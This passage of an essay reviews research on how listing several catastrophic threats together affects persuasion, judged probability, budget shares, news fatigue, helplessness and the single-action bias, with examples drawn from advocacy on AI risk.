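Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *"Top 10" reasons*, extended the idea to persuasion. They showed smokers either an official American list of ten reasons to quit or only the two strongest. On seven-point scales, smokers who read the short list rated the consequences of smoking as more severe (6.39 against 4.80) and were more inclined to quit (5.36 against 3.90). In a similar study, students who read three reasons to vote were more likely to say they would vote than those who read ten.

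Averaging can't fully explain the smoking result. When participants rated the reasons one at a time, the two strong ones averaged 6.61 for seriousness and the other eight averaged 5.79. The average of all ten is about 5.95, well above the 4.80 that smokers gave the long list. This comparison is rough, because the people who rated the reasons apparently included non-smokers. Perhaps the long list bored or annoyed people. Chance may also have exaggerated the effect, since only 34 smokers took part. The short list's advantage was about 0.9 standard deviations in that study, but only 0.3 in the largest study, where 223 people read either one reason or ten for applying to the University of Michigan.

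Krüger, Mata and Ihmels (2014), in *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited*, noticed that the people choosing an offer had seen both versions side by side, while the people judging it had seen only one. They ran three experiments to separate the effect of a person's role from the effect of seeing both versions. In either role, people preferred the bundle when they could compare it with the single item, and were largely indifferent when they saw only one version. These results suggest that a weaker item may fail to help rather than do harm. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, agree that people add when they compare two bundles, but report four studies in which people averaged when they judged one bundle alone.

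An audience usually hears only one version of a talk, so adding a minor threat would probably help the speaker little and might hurt. A foundation comparing a grant proposal on AI with one on AI and solar storms is more likely to give the second credit for also covering solar storms.

### When A + B seems less than A

Averaging can also lead to errors about quantities. Holmgren, Kabanshi and colleagues (2018), in *When A+B < A*, asked 55 people how many trees would compensate for the energy use of 150 conventional buildings, and how many for the same 150 plus 50 energy-efficient ones. The extra buildings also use energy, so the second group needs more trees, but participants thought it needed fewer. The 22 participants with degrees in energy-related fields made the same mistake. Holmgren, Andersson and Sörqvist, in *Averaging bias in environmental impact estimates*, had already found this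 error in estimates of carbon footprints.

Researchers have replicated the error several times, though not under all conditions. In *When more is less* (Ormesher, McCulloch and colleagues, 2026), participants rated the environmental impact of 15 conventional houses or non-recyclable bottles at 64 out of 100 on average. Adding 15 greener ones lowered the rating to 56. In a second experiment, 100 people judged 10, 20 or 40 non-recyclable cans or bottles, with and without 20 recyclable ones. The recyclable items lowered the ratings only when added to 40 non-recyclable ones. With 10 or 20, they made no significant difference, although they should have raised the ratings.

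Sörqvist and Marsh (2024), in *Questions and Answers in the Negative Footprint Illusion Paradigm*, likewise report that small sets produce a weak effect or none. They think people replace a hard question about the total with an easier one about how good or bad the items are. If people do this mainly when there are too many items to add up, a talk that names three threats may largely avoid the effect, while a report that names 33 may not.

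The kind of item also matters. In food experiments summarised by TABLE, a platform for debate about food systems, adding an organic apple to a meal lowered people's estimates of its environmental footprint, but adding an unsustainable side dish correctly raised them. A solar storm is more like the unsustainable side dish, because nobody thinks of it as good. Yet adding community service, which is also unpleasant, made the littering penalty seem milder. Perhaps an item weakens the overall impression when it looks trivial beside the others, as two hours of community service does beside a $750 fine. In that case, adding a minor threat to a list would weaken it, but adding one as serious as the first would do little harm.

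Participants in these experiments judged beads, hotels, penalties, buildings and bottles, not global catastrophes. The list of reasons to quit smoking comes closest because it included serious dangers, but the single decision to quit would avert all of them, whereas nuclear war, pandemics and AI each need different policies. Averaging might help explain why naming a second crisis reduced support for fuel taxes in the 17-country experiment, but few Europeans can have seen Covid or Russian aggression as a weak threat in April 2022.

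### Spelling out a disaster

Listing has a more encouraging effect on judgements of probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis H rather than an alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s, the support, is how strong the evidence for a description seems. Describing an event in more detail usually increases its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they would have overlooked. People therefore give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", though the two mean the same.

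To test whether people take the extra detail as a hint from the researcher, Tversky and Koehler asked people to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of their own phone number. The average estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100 percent, even though the digits came from people's own phone numbers and so could not be taken as hints.

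By the same logic, a speaker who names nuclear war, pandemics and AI should make "a global catastrophe this century" seem more likely than one who uses only that phrase. But the theory also implies that spelling out the alternatives to a hypothesis makes the hypothesis seem less likely, so describing other threats could make AI seem a less likely cause. Suppose a listener is judging what will cause the next global catastrophe, and AI has a support of 2 and "something else" a support of 3. The judged probability that AI will be the cause is 2 / (2 + 3), or 40 percent. If the speaker then describes pandemics and nuclear war, raising the support for "something else" to 5, the probability for AI drops to 2 / (2 + 5), or 29 percent. If the speaker instead describes several ways AI could cause a catastrophe, raising its support to 4, the probability rises to 4 / (4 + 3), or 57 percent.

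So one speech could make people more afraid of catastrophe in general but less inclined to expect one from AI. These numbers are invented, and the experiments behind the theory were not about speeches on global catastrophes.

The examples should also be plausible. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that spelling out unlikely examples can lower the judged probability of the whole category. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease". Far-fetched scenarios may therefore make the overall danger seem less likely, much as minor threats make it seem less severe.

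### Five chances of 2 percent

People who calculate correctly will also find a list more alarming than any item on it. If five catastrophes each have a 2 percent chance of happening this century, and are independent, the chance of escaping all five is 0.98⁵. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096,

or about 9.6 percent. (Independence matters here. If all five had the same cause and always happened together, the chance would be only 2 percent.)

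A listener can be alarmed by the 9.6 percent total without being alarmed by any one of the five catastrophes. A minister who acts only on risks above 5 percent, for example, would act on the total but dismiss each catastrophe on its own. The total also wouldn't make work on AI look especially worthwhile. If AI were one of the five, eliminating its risk would still leave a 7.8 percent chance of catastrophe from the other four. Going from 9.6 to 7.8 percent sounds like slow progress, and may even make the effort seem hopeless. The same work, with nearly the same reduction, sounds like solving a problem when it is described as cutting AI risk from 2 percent to zero.

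The total is a better argument for measures that would help with all five catastrophes, such as emergency food reserves. A speaker who wants support for safety tests on AI systems still has to explain why the 2 percent from AI is worth reducing.

### Equal shares

When people divide something among the categories on a list, they tend to make the shares more equal than they otherwise would. The psychologist Craig Fox and colleagues call this partition dependence, because the shares depend on how the possibilities are split into categories. In 2003 Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, and others how likely it was that the week's hottest day would be Sunday. The first wording brings to mind two possibilities, that Sunday will be hottest or that it won't, while the second brings to mind seven, one for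 each day. Answers leaned towards one half with the first wording and one seventh with the second. Fox and other colleagues later found that people also lean towards equal shares when they divide money among options.

A simple model of this is

new share = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × p,

where p is the share a category would get without the list, n is the number of categories, and λ is how strongly people lean towards equal shares, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The table applies it to a foundation dividing a budget among five threats, with λ set at 0.5. The starting shares are invented.

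| Threat | Share without the list | Share with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 50% | 35% |
| Nuclear war | 20% | 20% |
| Pandemics | 15% | 17.5% |
| AI | 10% | 15% |
| Asteroids | 5% | 12.5% |

An equal share would be 20 percent. Climate change starts above that and its share shrinks, while pandemics, AI and asteroids start below it and their shares grow. The asteroid budget more than doubles, regardless of how dangerous asteroids are.

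Whoever chooses the categories can therefore influence the result. If people divided their concern equally among nuclear war, climate change, biological threats and AI, AI would get 25 percent. If the list combined biological threats and AI as "emerging technologies", and people split that category's third equally between the two, AI would get about 17 percent. A campaigner for AI safety would do better if AI had its own heading, and better still if it had two, such as loss of control and AI-designed weapons.

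Researchers have not shown that people divide concern about global catastrophes this way, but there is related evidence from ordinary causes of death. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, as they would if they leaned towards equal shares. But the researchers identified several possible sources of the errors, including how much people hear about each cause and how memorable it is.

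A foundation that raises AI's share of its budget from 10 to 15 percent gives AI 50 percent more money. But a tendency to give each threat an equal share doesn't help a speaker who would otherwise have spent the whole talk on AI.

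## Issue fatigue and the sense of helplessness

Participants in the list experiments read their material once. But people who warn of catastrophes repeat themselves for years, and audiences may stop listening because they are tired of the subject or see nothing they can do about it. Bundling could ease or worsen either problem.

### What issue fatigue is

Issue fatigue is weariness from long exposure to an issue, which leads people to avoid it. Research on it began in Germany in 2014, when Kuhlmann, Schumann and Wolling, in *I Don’t Want to See or Hear Anything More about That!*, interviewed 13 people about television news and surveyed another 366. They suspected that some viewers resist or avoid a topic after a long period of heavy news coverage. In *Negative effects of long-lasting media attention to public issues on recipients*, Gurr, Schumann and Metag (2022) write that fatigued people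 are less willing to think about the issue, feel overloaded with information about it, and become increasingly bored, annoyed and angry.

Only people who have followed an issue can become tired of it in this sense, so the people a campaign loses to issue fatigue used to pay attention.

Gurr and Metag (2021), in *Examining Avoidance of Ongoing Political Issues in the News*, measured fatigue with Brexit among Swiss adults. They surveyed the same people up to three times between April and June 2019, when Britain kept postponing its departure from the EU, and analysed the answers of 796. Each person rated nine statements from 1 to 5, and their average rating was their fatigue score. Four statements were about overload and two about emotion ("This issue gets on my nerves" and "This issue makes me angry"). The other three, such as "I follow this issue with attention", counted in reverse.

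Participants also reported how often they had avoided the issue in the past week. When a person's fatigue rose by one point, their score for skipping reports on Brexit rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their score for giving up on a report partway or letting their attention wander rose by 0.21 points. Gurr and Metag compared each person with themselves over time, so lasting differences in temperament or education can't explain the results.

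The results don't show that fatigue leads to later avoidance, because Gurr and Metag compared fatigue and avoidance within the same survey waves. Testing this would require checking whether people who were more fatigued in April skipped more reports in May, after controlling for how many they skipped in April. Avoidance could also cause fatigue, if people who stop reading about Brexit for some other reason then lose interest in the details. Part of the link may come from the survey questions themselves, since someone who skips every article on Brexit can hardly agree that they follow it with attention.

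Average fatigue also barely changed over the two months, at 2.71, 2.70 and 2.71. People who dropped out of the study had been more fatigued at the start than those who stayed, so their absence may hide a rise. Or perhaps most people who were going to tire of Brexit had already done so, nearly three years after the referendum.

People tired of Brexit did not avoid conversations about it significantly more often than others. Gurr and Metag suggest that they may have welcomed a chance to complain about it, or to hear from friends what they had missed in the news. If the same is true of AI risk, a person who no longer opens articles about it might still discuss it with a colleague.

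### Other reasons for tuning out

Issue fatigue can develop without competition from other issues, whereas crowding out and the finite pool of worry both involve it. A reader may stop opening articles about AI risk because they are tired of the subject, or because a war has broken out and they are following that instead, which is crowding out. On a quiet news day, the reader who was following the war should return to AI, while the tired reader should still skip it.

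Compassion fatigue is a loss of sympathy after repeated exposure to other people's suffering. Researchers first used the term for nurses and others who care for people in distress, and later for news audiences. Issue fatigue can also occur with topics that have no victims, such as Brexit. In 1996 Katherine Kinnick, Dean Krugman and Glen Cameron surveyed Americans about AIDS, homelessness, violent crime and child abuse, and found that a person could be worn out by one problem but not another.

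People may also stop believing warnings after false alarms, whereas a tired reader may still believe them. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where a larger share of recent tornado warnings had been false, presumably because fewer people took shelter. Bundling could increase disbelief if it led a speaker to make more predictions that might visibly fail, such as five disasters by 2030 instead of one. But if the speaker says that each disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening this century, a decade without any of them does little to discredit the warning.

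Finally, the reader may have turned away from the news as a whole, which is much easier to measure than fatigue with one issue.

### How many people avoid the news

In 2026, 42 percent of people across 48 countries and territories said they sometimes or often avoided the news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). This was about the same as the year before, but up from 29 percent in 2017. The figure was 60 percent or more in Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Turkey. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of more than 3,500 American adults, about half were worn out by the amount of news and six in ten had cut back on it.

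The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* gives the latest figures on why people avoid the news. It asked 68,542 people who did so at least occasionally, and they could choose more than one reason.

| Reason for avoiding the news | Share of avoiders |
|---|---|
| It has a negative effect on my mood | 39% |
| I am worn out by the amount of news | 31% |
| There is too much coverage of conflict or war | 30% |
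| There is too much coverage of politics | 29% |
| There is nothing I can do with the information | 20% |
| It leads to arguments I would rather avoid | 18% |
| It doesn't feel relevant to my life | 18% |
| It is too hard to understand | 9% |

About 70 percent of everyone surveyed avoided news. Roughly 22 percent of the whole sample did so because the amount wore them out, and 14 percent because they could do nothing with the information.

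A 51-year-old British woman told the researchers that there were "multiple, enormous and overwhelming horrific situations" everywhere and that it was too much. The survey can't isolate the effect of bundling, although her answer sounds like a complaint about it. News bulletins cover many troubles, along with sport and celebrity scandals, whether or not anyone presents the troubles as one crisis. People worn out by the amount of news may be tired of one story that never ends, of several disasters at once, or of notifications on their phones.

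In the 2026 figures, news avoidance in Norway was 9 percentage points higher than a year earlier. The Reuters Institute suggests two likely causes: the crisis over Greenland's future and heavy coverage of two scandals involving the crown princess. If both contributed, Norwegians were avoiding royal scandals as well as a serious international crisis. Avoidance also rose by 7 points in Denmark, which governs Greenland's foreign affairs and defence, so the Greenland crisis alone may have been enough to raise avoidance there.

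### Threats without a workable response

The people who said they could do nothing with the news were describing helplessness, which, unlike fatigue, can set in the first time someone hears a warning. The Reuters Institute found that younger people were more likely to say they felt powerless against problems such as economic insecurity and climate change.

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, an influential theory of how people react to frightening messages. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they consider whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. People who think they could respond effectively try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. People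 who see no workable response try to control their fear instead, by denying the threat, dismissing the speaker or avoiding the subject.

Witte's questionnaire for health workers is scored by subtracting a person's score for the threat from their score for the response. A positive result suggests that the person will deal with the danger, and a negative one that they will deal with their fear instead. On this account, bundling threats can make people defensive if it raises the threat score more than the response score. Suppose a listener gives the threat from AI a 5 and a proposal for compulsory safety tests a 6, for a result of 1. If the speaker then adds pandemics and nuclear war but proposes nothing more, the threat score might rise to 8 and the result drop to −2. If the speaker also describes workable measures against the new threats and the response score rises to 9, the result returns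 to 1.

Experiments provide stronger support for including a remedy in a frightening message than for the claim that fear backfires without one. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 participants. Frightening messages generally changed people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction, and they worked better when they told people what they could do. The researchers found no conditions in which such messages backfired.

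Much of this research concerns health, where people can often protect themselves by acting alone. Nuclear war has no equivalent of a vaccine. To feel effective against AI risk, a listener has to believe that a letter might influence a legislator, that enough other people will write, and that the resulting law will work. Listeners therefore probably start with less confidence that acting will help, and a speaker who also describes other threats has less time to build that confidence.

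### People one cannot help

Even people who can do something useful may be discouraged by thinking about what they can't do. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, people were less willing to send clean water that could save 4,500 lives to a refugee camp of 250,000 than to one of 11,000. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga call this kind of discouragement "pseudoinefficacy" in their 2015 paper of the same name. It is "pseudo" because the help would do just as much good in either camp.

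In Västfjäll and colleagues' first experiment, 94 Swedish students received 70 kronor and a letter asking them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some read about one starving child, either a girl named Rokia or a boy named Moussa. Others read about both and learned that their money would go to only one of them. Students who read about one child were willing to give 26.5 kronor on average, compared with 20.2 for those who read about two. The researchers think the thought of the child who would get nothing put people off. But the second group also didn't know which child they would be helping, which could have reduced their giving.

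The other experiments in the paper removed the uncertainty, but they measured feelings instead of donations. In the largest, 543 Americans rated from 0 to 100 how much "warm glow", the pleasure of doing good, they would expect from donating to help a child. The average was 54.9 when the child appeared alone, 50.8 when shown with one child they couldn't help, and 47.1 when shown with six, a total drop of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect didn't appear in every comparison. Among people who judged only one version, those who could help two children but not a third expected slightly more warm glow than those who saw only the two, though the difference was not significant.

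Two further experiments tested why the glow fades. In one, Västfjäll and colleagues replaced the six children with six neutral shapes, and the warm glow stayed about the same. In the other, they used six unpleasant pictures unrelated to the child, including one of a shark, and the warm glow fell about as much as it did with the children. So any bad feeling may be enough to reduce the glow, even one that has nothing to do with whether people can help. By the same reasoning, a photograph of a mushroom cloud beside an appeal for AI safety could make the appeal less attractive even to people who believe that nuclear war is entirely preventable.

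Not everyone reacts this way. *Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, reports that some people felt less good about helping and helped less, while others felt bad about the people they couldn't help and became more motivated to help those they could. Bundling catastrophes might therefore discourage some listeners and motivate others.

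Applying these results to global catastrophes requires several assumptions that these experiments did not test. A listener who supports safety tests for AI is partly protecting themselves, and may not expect a warm glow. Unlike the six children, the other threats in a bundle are not beyond help. A speaker could mention that other organisations are working on pandemics and nuclear weapons, which might reduce any discouragement.

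### Whether variety delays fatigue

Bundling threats could plausibly tire people sooner, because the warnings never end, or keep them from tiring of any one threat, because the subject changes. In Gurr and Metag's account, people tire of an issue partly because information about it stops seeming new, and a different threat would be new.

Suppose a weekly newsletter carries one article in each issue, and readers tire of a subject after 20 articles. If every article is about AI, they tire of it after 20 weeks. If the newsletter rotates among AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, they tire of AI after 80 weeks. Rotating the subjects delays their fatigue, but they still read only 20 articles about AI before it sets in.

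Rotation does better if fatigue fades with rest. Suppose each article on AI adds one unit of fatigue, each week without one removes 0.2 units, and readers give up at 20 units. With a four-week rotation, they read 49 articles on AI over nearly four years before giving up. A newsletter that covered only AI and came out every fourth week would do equally well on these assumptions. The articles on other threats would mainly help keep readers subscribed in the meantime.

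All of this assumes that readers see the four threats as separate subjects. If they see every article as more bad news about the end of the world, they will tire of the whole newsletter after 20 weeks, having read only five articles on AI. Bundling may therefore delay fatigue if people get tired of particular threats, but speed it up if they get tired of catastrophe in general.

There is little evidence on whether people tire of particular issues or of news in general. Kinnick and colleagues found that people can be worn out by one social problem and not another, which suggests that fatigue attaches to particular issues. But many people say the sheer amount of news wears them out, which suggests a more general weariness. The Reuters Institute's 2026 report describes audiences facing one political, economic or technological upheaval after another, yet overall news avoidance hardly changed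 that year. This is weak evidence against the idea that every additional crisis drives more people away, although avoidance might have fallen in a calmer year.

Both predictions remain conjecture. Gurr and Metag studied fatigue with a single issue, and the Digital News Report's survey questions cover news in general. Researchers at TU Ilmenau, a German university with a project on issue fatigue, write that scientists still don't know much about it. An organisation with a large mailing list could test the predictions by randomly sending some subscribers a newsletter about AI alone, some a newsletter that rotates through subjects, and others a newsletter that covers every threat each week. It would need to ask subscribers regularly how tired they were of AI and of catastrophes in general, then check whether the tired ones opened fewer newsletters the following month.

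People also read about AI in stories on chatbots, share prices and homework. Readers who tire of the topic because of those stories may skip even the first warning they see about losing control of AI. An article about pandemics that explains how AI could help someone design a virus might still reach them. This is an inference from how issue fatigue works, and it would be wrong if readers sharply distinguish AI as a product from AI as a danger.

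## The single-action bias

The single-action bias is the tendency to take one protective step against a threat and then neglect further useful ones. Even someone who is neither tired of a threat nor helpless against it may sign a petition and then feel that the matter is dealt with. If the bias also applies to groups of threats, a speaker who names AI, pandemics and nuclear war together might get one action from a listener who would have taken three after hearing about each threat separately.

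### Farmers in Illinois and Argentina

The idea came from surveys of farmers. According to Roston (2022), *Climate change measures are a lot more popular than Americans think*, Elke Weber took her first faculty job at the University of Illinois in the late 1980s and began working with agricultural economists who wanted to know how local farmers thought about climate change. Weber (1998), *Perception and expectation of climate change*, a book chapter that later papers usually date to 1997, reported the results for 48 farmers, about half of whom did not believe in global warming.

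Concerned farmers tended to respond in one of three ways. Some changed how they grew their crops, for example by irrigating. Some changed how they sold them, for example by fixing prices in advance on the futures market. Others lobbied the government for help. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, recalls that they "hardly ever" did more than one of these. In Roston's stronger version, no farmer even considered more than one. Neither Weber nor Roston gives a count, and if only the believers were concerned, the pattern is based on about two dozen people.

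Weber's explanation is that worry raises a "flag" that action is needed. The first step a person takes relieves the worry and removes the flag, even if that step wasn't the most effective one. The person then has no motive to do more. Weber suggests that this served people well when a single action was usually enough to escape a danger.

Roston describes the mechanism a little differently, writing that once farmers found a technique they liked, they seemed to lose sight of the others. That could happen before a farmer had acted or felt any relief. Weber's other example, radiologists who stop looking after they find one abnormality on an X-ray, also fits the flag explanation poorly. A doctor who has just found a lesion has little reason to feel relieved, and may stop because the search seems to be over.

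Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004), in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*, looked for the bias in the 14 Argentine farmers whose worries shifted after they saw a forecast of a dry spring. The farmers rated from 0 to 10 how much attention they expected to give to four kinds of decision, such as which crops to plant and how to price them. The bias predicts that farmers who planned to concentrate on one kind would plan to neglect the others, but they didn't. After the forecast, expected attention to pricing rose from 7.8 to 8.4, and attention to the other three hardly changed. Hansen and colleagues point out that the decisions were hypothetical, so no farmer had yet done anything that could relieve the worry.

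They did find support in what farmers had done on their own land. Farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) and less likely to have taken out crop insurance (−0.47). But only 8 percent of the farmers irrigated, and at most 27 people answered the questionnaires, so the first correlation depends on about two farmers and is roughly what we would get if neither happened to have grain storage.

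The second correlation, −0.47, is hard to reconcile with the report's own figures, in which 74 percent of farmers had storage and 83 percent used insurance. If the same farmers answered both questions, at least 57 percent had both, and the correlation between two yes-or-no answers in those proportions can't be lower than about −0.27. The reported value presumably comes from a differently worded question or a smaller group. Every farmer had also used futures contracts to price crops that season, so more than half seem to have had at least three kinds of protection. That is an odd result for a study often cited in support of the single-action bias.

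### Why counting steps isn't enough

Even if a large survey found that most people who acted had taken exactly one step, it would not show that the first step stopped them from taking a second. Suppose each of three precautions appeals to 20 percent of farmers, and taking one has no effect on taking another. In that case, 51.2 percent of farmers will take none, 38.4 percent will take one, 9.6 percent will take two and 0.8 percent will take all three. Of the farmers who do anything, 79 percent take a single step. A researcher might conclude that farmers rarely do more than one thing, although the only thing holding them back is that each precaution is unpopular.

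Farmers might also stop after one precaution because they have run out of money, or because the first makes a second unnecessary. Suppose a drought would cost a farmer $100,000 and has a one-in-five chance of happening each year, for an expected annual loss of $20,000. Irrigation costs $8,000 a year and prevents 90 percent of the loss, which leaves $2,000. Drought-resistant seed costs $3,000 a year and halves whatever loss remains. The seed would save $10,000 a year without irrigation but only $1,000 with it, so a farmer who cares only about average income should irrigate and not buy the seed.

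If irrigation prevented only 20 percent of the loss, the same farmer would still expect to lose $16,000 a year. The seed would then save $8,000, and stopping after irrigation would be a mistake. The two cases look identical in a survey that counts steps. A researcher has to know how much risk remains and what it would cost to reduce it before calling it a bias to stop.

To show that relief is the cause, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to take a first step, measure worry before and after, and then offer everyone a second step that was clearly worth taking. The single-action bias predicts that people who took the first step will worry less and take the second step less often, and that those whose worry fell most will be the most likely to refuse.

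### Licensing and risk compensation

Writers sometimes confuse the single-action bias with two other theories, which predict that a good deed or a precaution will have disappointing consequences. One is risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety measure by taking more risk. A household that has just fitted a flood barrier shows the single-action bias if its members stop worrying and never buy insurance. It shows risk compensation if they feel so well protected that they move the piano into the basement.

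Moral licensing is the use of past good behaviour to excuse later self-indulgence, and it does not require worry. Someone who has given up meat for the sake of the climate might feel entitled to a long flight, but the flood barrier earns its owners little moral credit because it protects their own house. In 2015 Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg combined 91 studies of moral licensing and estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. However, *More green than gray?* (Geiger, Brick and colleagues, 2021) notes that several studies have cast doubt on whether the effect replicates.

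The best way for a campaigner to respond may depend on which explanation applies. A listener who has stopped worrying may need a reminder of how much danger remains, while one who feels they have earned a rest might respond better to a message that presents the first step as part of who they are. If the first step was enough, the campaigner has no reason to ask for more.

### Whether one act discourages the next

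Psychologists use the term "spillover" for the effect of one behaviour on another. Spillover is positive if the first behaviour makes the second more likely and negative if it makes the second less likely, so the single-action bias predicts negative spillover. Most of the research concerns environmental behaviour, for example whether people who start recycling go on to save energy.

*Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined 20 studies that measured 60 such effects. Encouraging a first behaviour raised people's intentions to perform a second by 0.17 standard deviations, but lowered what they actually did by 0.03. Support for environmental policies fell by 0.01. A randomly chosen person who had received the encouragement would have stronger intentions than one who hadn't about 55 times in 100, and would do more about 49 times in 100.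 The fall in behaviour was statistically significant, but too small to matter much to a campaign.

Two years later Geiger and colleagues updated the analysis with 18 more studies, for a total of 38 studies and 26,613 participants. The effect on intentions was almost the same, at 0.15, and the effect on behaviour was 0.01, with a 95 percent chance of lying between −0.13 and 0.16. If 30 percent of an audience would normally take a second step, that range means about 26 to 36 percent would do so after taking a first. They concluded that the evidence strongly favoured no spillover on behaviour.

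An average near zero can hide effects in opposite directions. Geiger and colleagues explain that a first act can lead people to see themselves as environmentally friendly and want to behave consistently, but it can also give them an excuse to relax. The two effects may cancel out. Positive spillover was most likely when the original intervention left people a choice, gave them a reason and appealed to doing the right thing, without financial rewards or penalties. Maki and colleagues found it more likely when the two behaviours were similar.

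These meta-analyses are good evidence that taking one action doesn't generally discourage people from taking another. They are a weaker test of Weber's mechanism, in which an action relieves the fear that would prompt further action, because few people recycle out of fear.

The studies that look worst for campaigners concern support for policy. In 2017 Seth Werfel published survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. People randomly assigned to report the energy they had saved since the Fukushima nuclear accident were less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, especially if they had saved energy in many ways. But people in the comparison group had presumably saved energy too and simply weren't asked to think about it first, so the experiment measured the effect of recalling an act, not of performing one. Werfel also attributed the result more to a change in judgement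 than to relief, because people who thought about their own efforts came to see individual action as more important relative to regulation.

In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported six experiments in which support for a carbon tax fell when people were also offered a "nudge", a policy that would enrol households in green electricity unless they opted out. Nobody had taken any action here either. The researchers thought the nudge gave people false hope of a painless solution, and the loss of support disappeared when they told people how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

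Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Weber concluded in 2021 that focusing on personal sustainable behaviour "rarely hinders and can boost" support for climate policy. Together with the average of −0.01 from Maki and colleagues, this suggests that Werfel's result is real but unusual.

Some climate researchers nevertheless base advice on the bias. In *Correlates of Collective Behavioral Engagement*, Garton argues that because people may stop after one action, steering them towards private actions such as recycling could keep them from taking a more useful collective one. Garton also cites a 2018 study by Hall and colleagues, in which correlations between private actions and support for various climate policies ranged from −0.08 to 0.19. These correlations are too weak to suggest that private action either leads to policy support or replaces it. Asking for the most useful action first is still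 sensible, because some people will only ever take one, whatever their reason.

### Protecting a house from floods

Flood protection is a better test of the flag theory than recycling, because people do it partly out of fear and can usually take several worthwhile steps. In *One and done?*, Noll, Filatova and Need (2022) surveyed 4,688 households in coastal areas of the United States, China, Indonesia and the Netherlands. They asked households whether they had made, intended to make or didn't intend to make each of eight changes to the home, such as strengthening the foundations, raising the electricity meter and installing a pump.

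Households that planned one change tended to plan others. After Noll and colleagues controlled for worry, cost and other factors, each additional planned change multiplied the odds that a household planned any particular other one by between 1.8 and 2.8. This is the opposite of settling on one change and neglecting the rest, although planning a change relieves less worry than completing it.

Past changes provide a closer test of the bias. They seem to contradict it even more clearly, but the researchers' method could produce that result even if past changes had no influence on new plans. In their full analysis, each change a household had already made went with 30 to 100 percent higher odds of planning another. That analysis compares households with the same number of other plans. For example, one household might have made none of seven possible changes and plan two of them, while another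 has made five and plans the remaining two. The second household will almost certainly look keener on an eighth change, because it plans everything it has left.

When Noll and colleagues left other plans out of the analysis, past changes had only a small effect, which wasn't statistically significant in three of the eight cases. This still counts against the single-action bias, which would predict a large negative effect. But households in dangerous places have reason both to have acted before and to act again, which could hide some tendency to stop.

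Worry may also be a less dependable motive than the flag theory assumes. In the same study, it mattered much less once the researchers took other plans into account. They suggest that worry influences whether a household does anything, while cost and confidence determine what it does. *It's not just risk—it's responsibility* reports that by 2023 the best predictor of whether households intended to protect their homes was feeling responsible for doing so, and that worry had become less important. People who act out of responsibility have no particular reason to stop when they feel less worried.

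### One act for a whole bundle

Nobody seems to have tested the single-action bias on a bundle of catastrophes, so what follows extends the theory. The effect would depend on whether a listener worries about each threat separately or has one general worry about the whole bundle. Suppose a woman attends a talk on AI, pandemics and nuclear war and then gives $20 to a group that works on vaccines. If she worries about each threat separately, the donation relieves only her worry about pandemics, and she may still write to her legislator about AI. If she has one general worry that the world is in danger, the donation relieves it, and she does nothing about AI even though it was part of what worried her.

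The way the speaker describes the threats could affect which of these happens. A talk that treats them as one crisis, as discussions of a polycrisis often do, seems more likely to produce a single flag than one that gives each threat its own explanation and remedy. This would be a disadvantage of stressing how threats are connected, and a campaigner would have to weigh it against the benefits of a causal account.

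When threats are bundled vaguely, people may also choose the easiest act. A speaker who talks only about AI can ask everyone to support compulsory safety tests, but after a talk on every threat to civilisation, almost anything seems to count as a response, including sharing the video. If relief doesn't depend on how useful the act is, people have no reason to prefer a difficult one. The single-action bias would keep a listener from doing more after a first step, whereas pseudoinefficacy, the discouragement people feel about those they can't help, might keep them from taking that step at all.

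Governments might behave similarly. Roston suggests that whole populations are prone to the bias, and that Americans might think climate policy was complete once the Inflation Reduction Act, the large 2022 climate law, had passed. By the same reasoning, a legislature that passed a general law on catastrophic risk might feel that it had dealt with AI. This is only an analogy. Legislatures move on for many reasons, including a crowded calendar and the effort of assembling another majority, and a law can also create officials whose job is to ask for further action.

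If the extension is right, a speaker who bundles threats should ask for one specific act on AI before offering anything easier. Hagmann and colleagues' results suggest the speaker should also say plainly how little the easy option achieves. Asking for a monthly donation or membership of an organisation would avoid part of the problem, because a person decides once and the help continues.

Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving everyone the same talk on AI and pandemics, then asking a random half to sign a petition on pandemics. Afterwards they would measure everyone's worry about AI and invite them to write a letter about it. If the signers worried less about AI and wrote fewer letters than the others, the relief from signing would have spread from one threat to the other.

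### Giving after disasters

The closest evidence comes from charity. Someone who gives money after a disaster has acted on one cause, and economists can check whether that person then gives less to other causes. There is some reason to expect this, since Americans' total giving has stayed at around 2 percent of national income for decades, as it would if people had a fixed amount to give.

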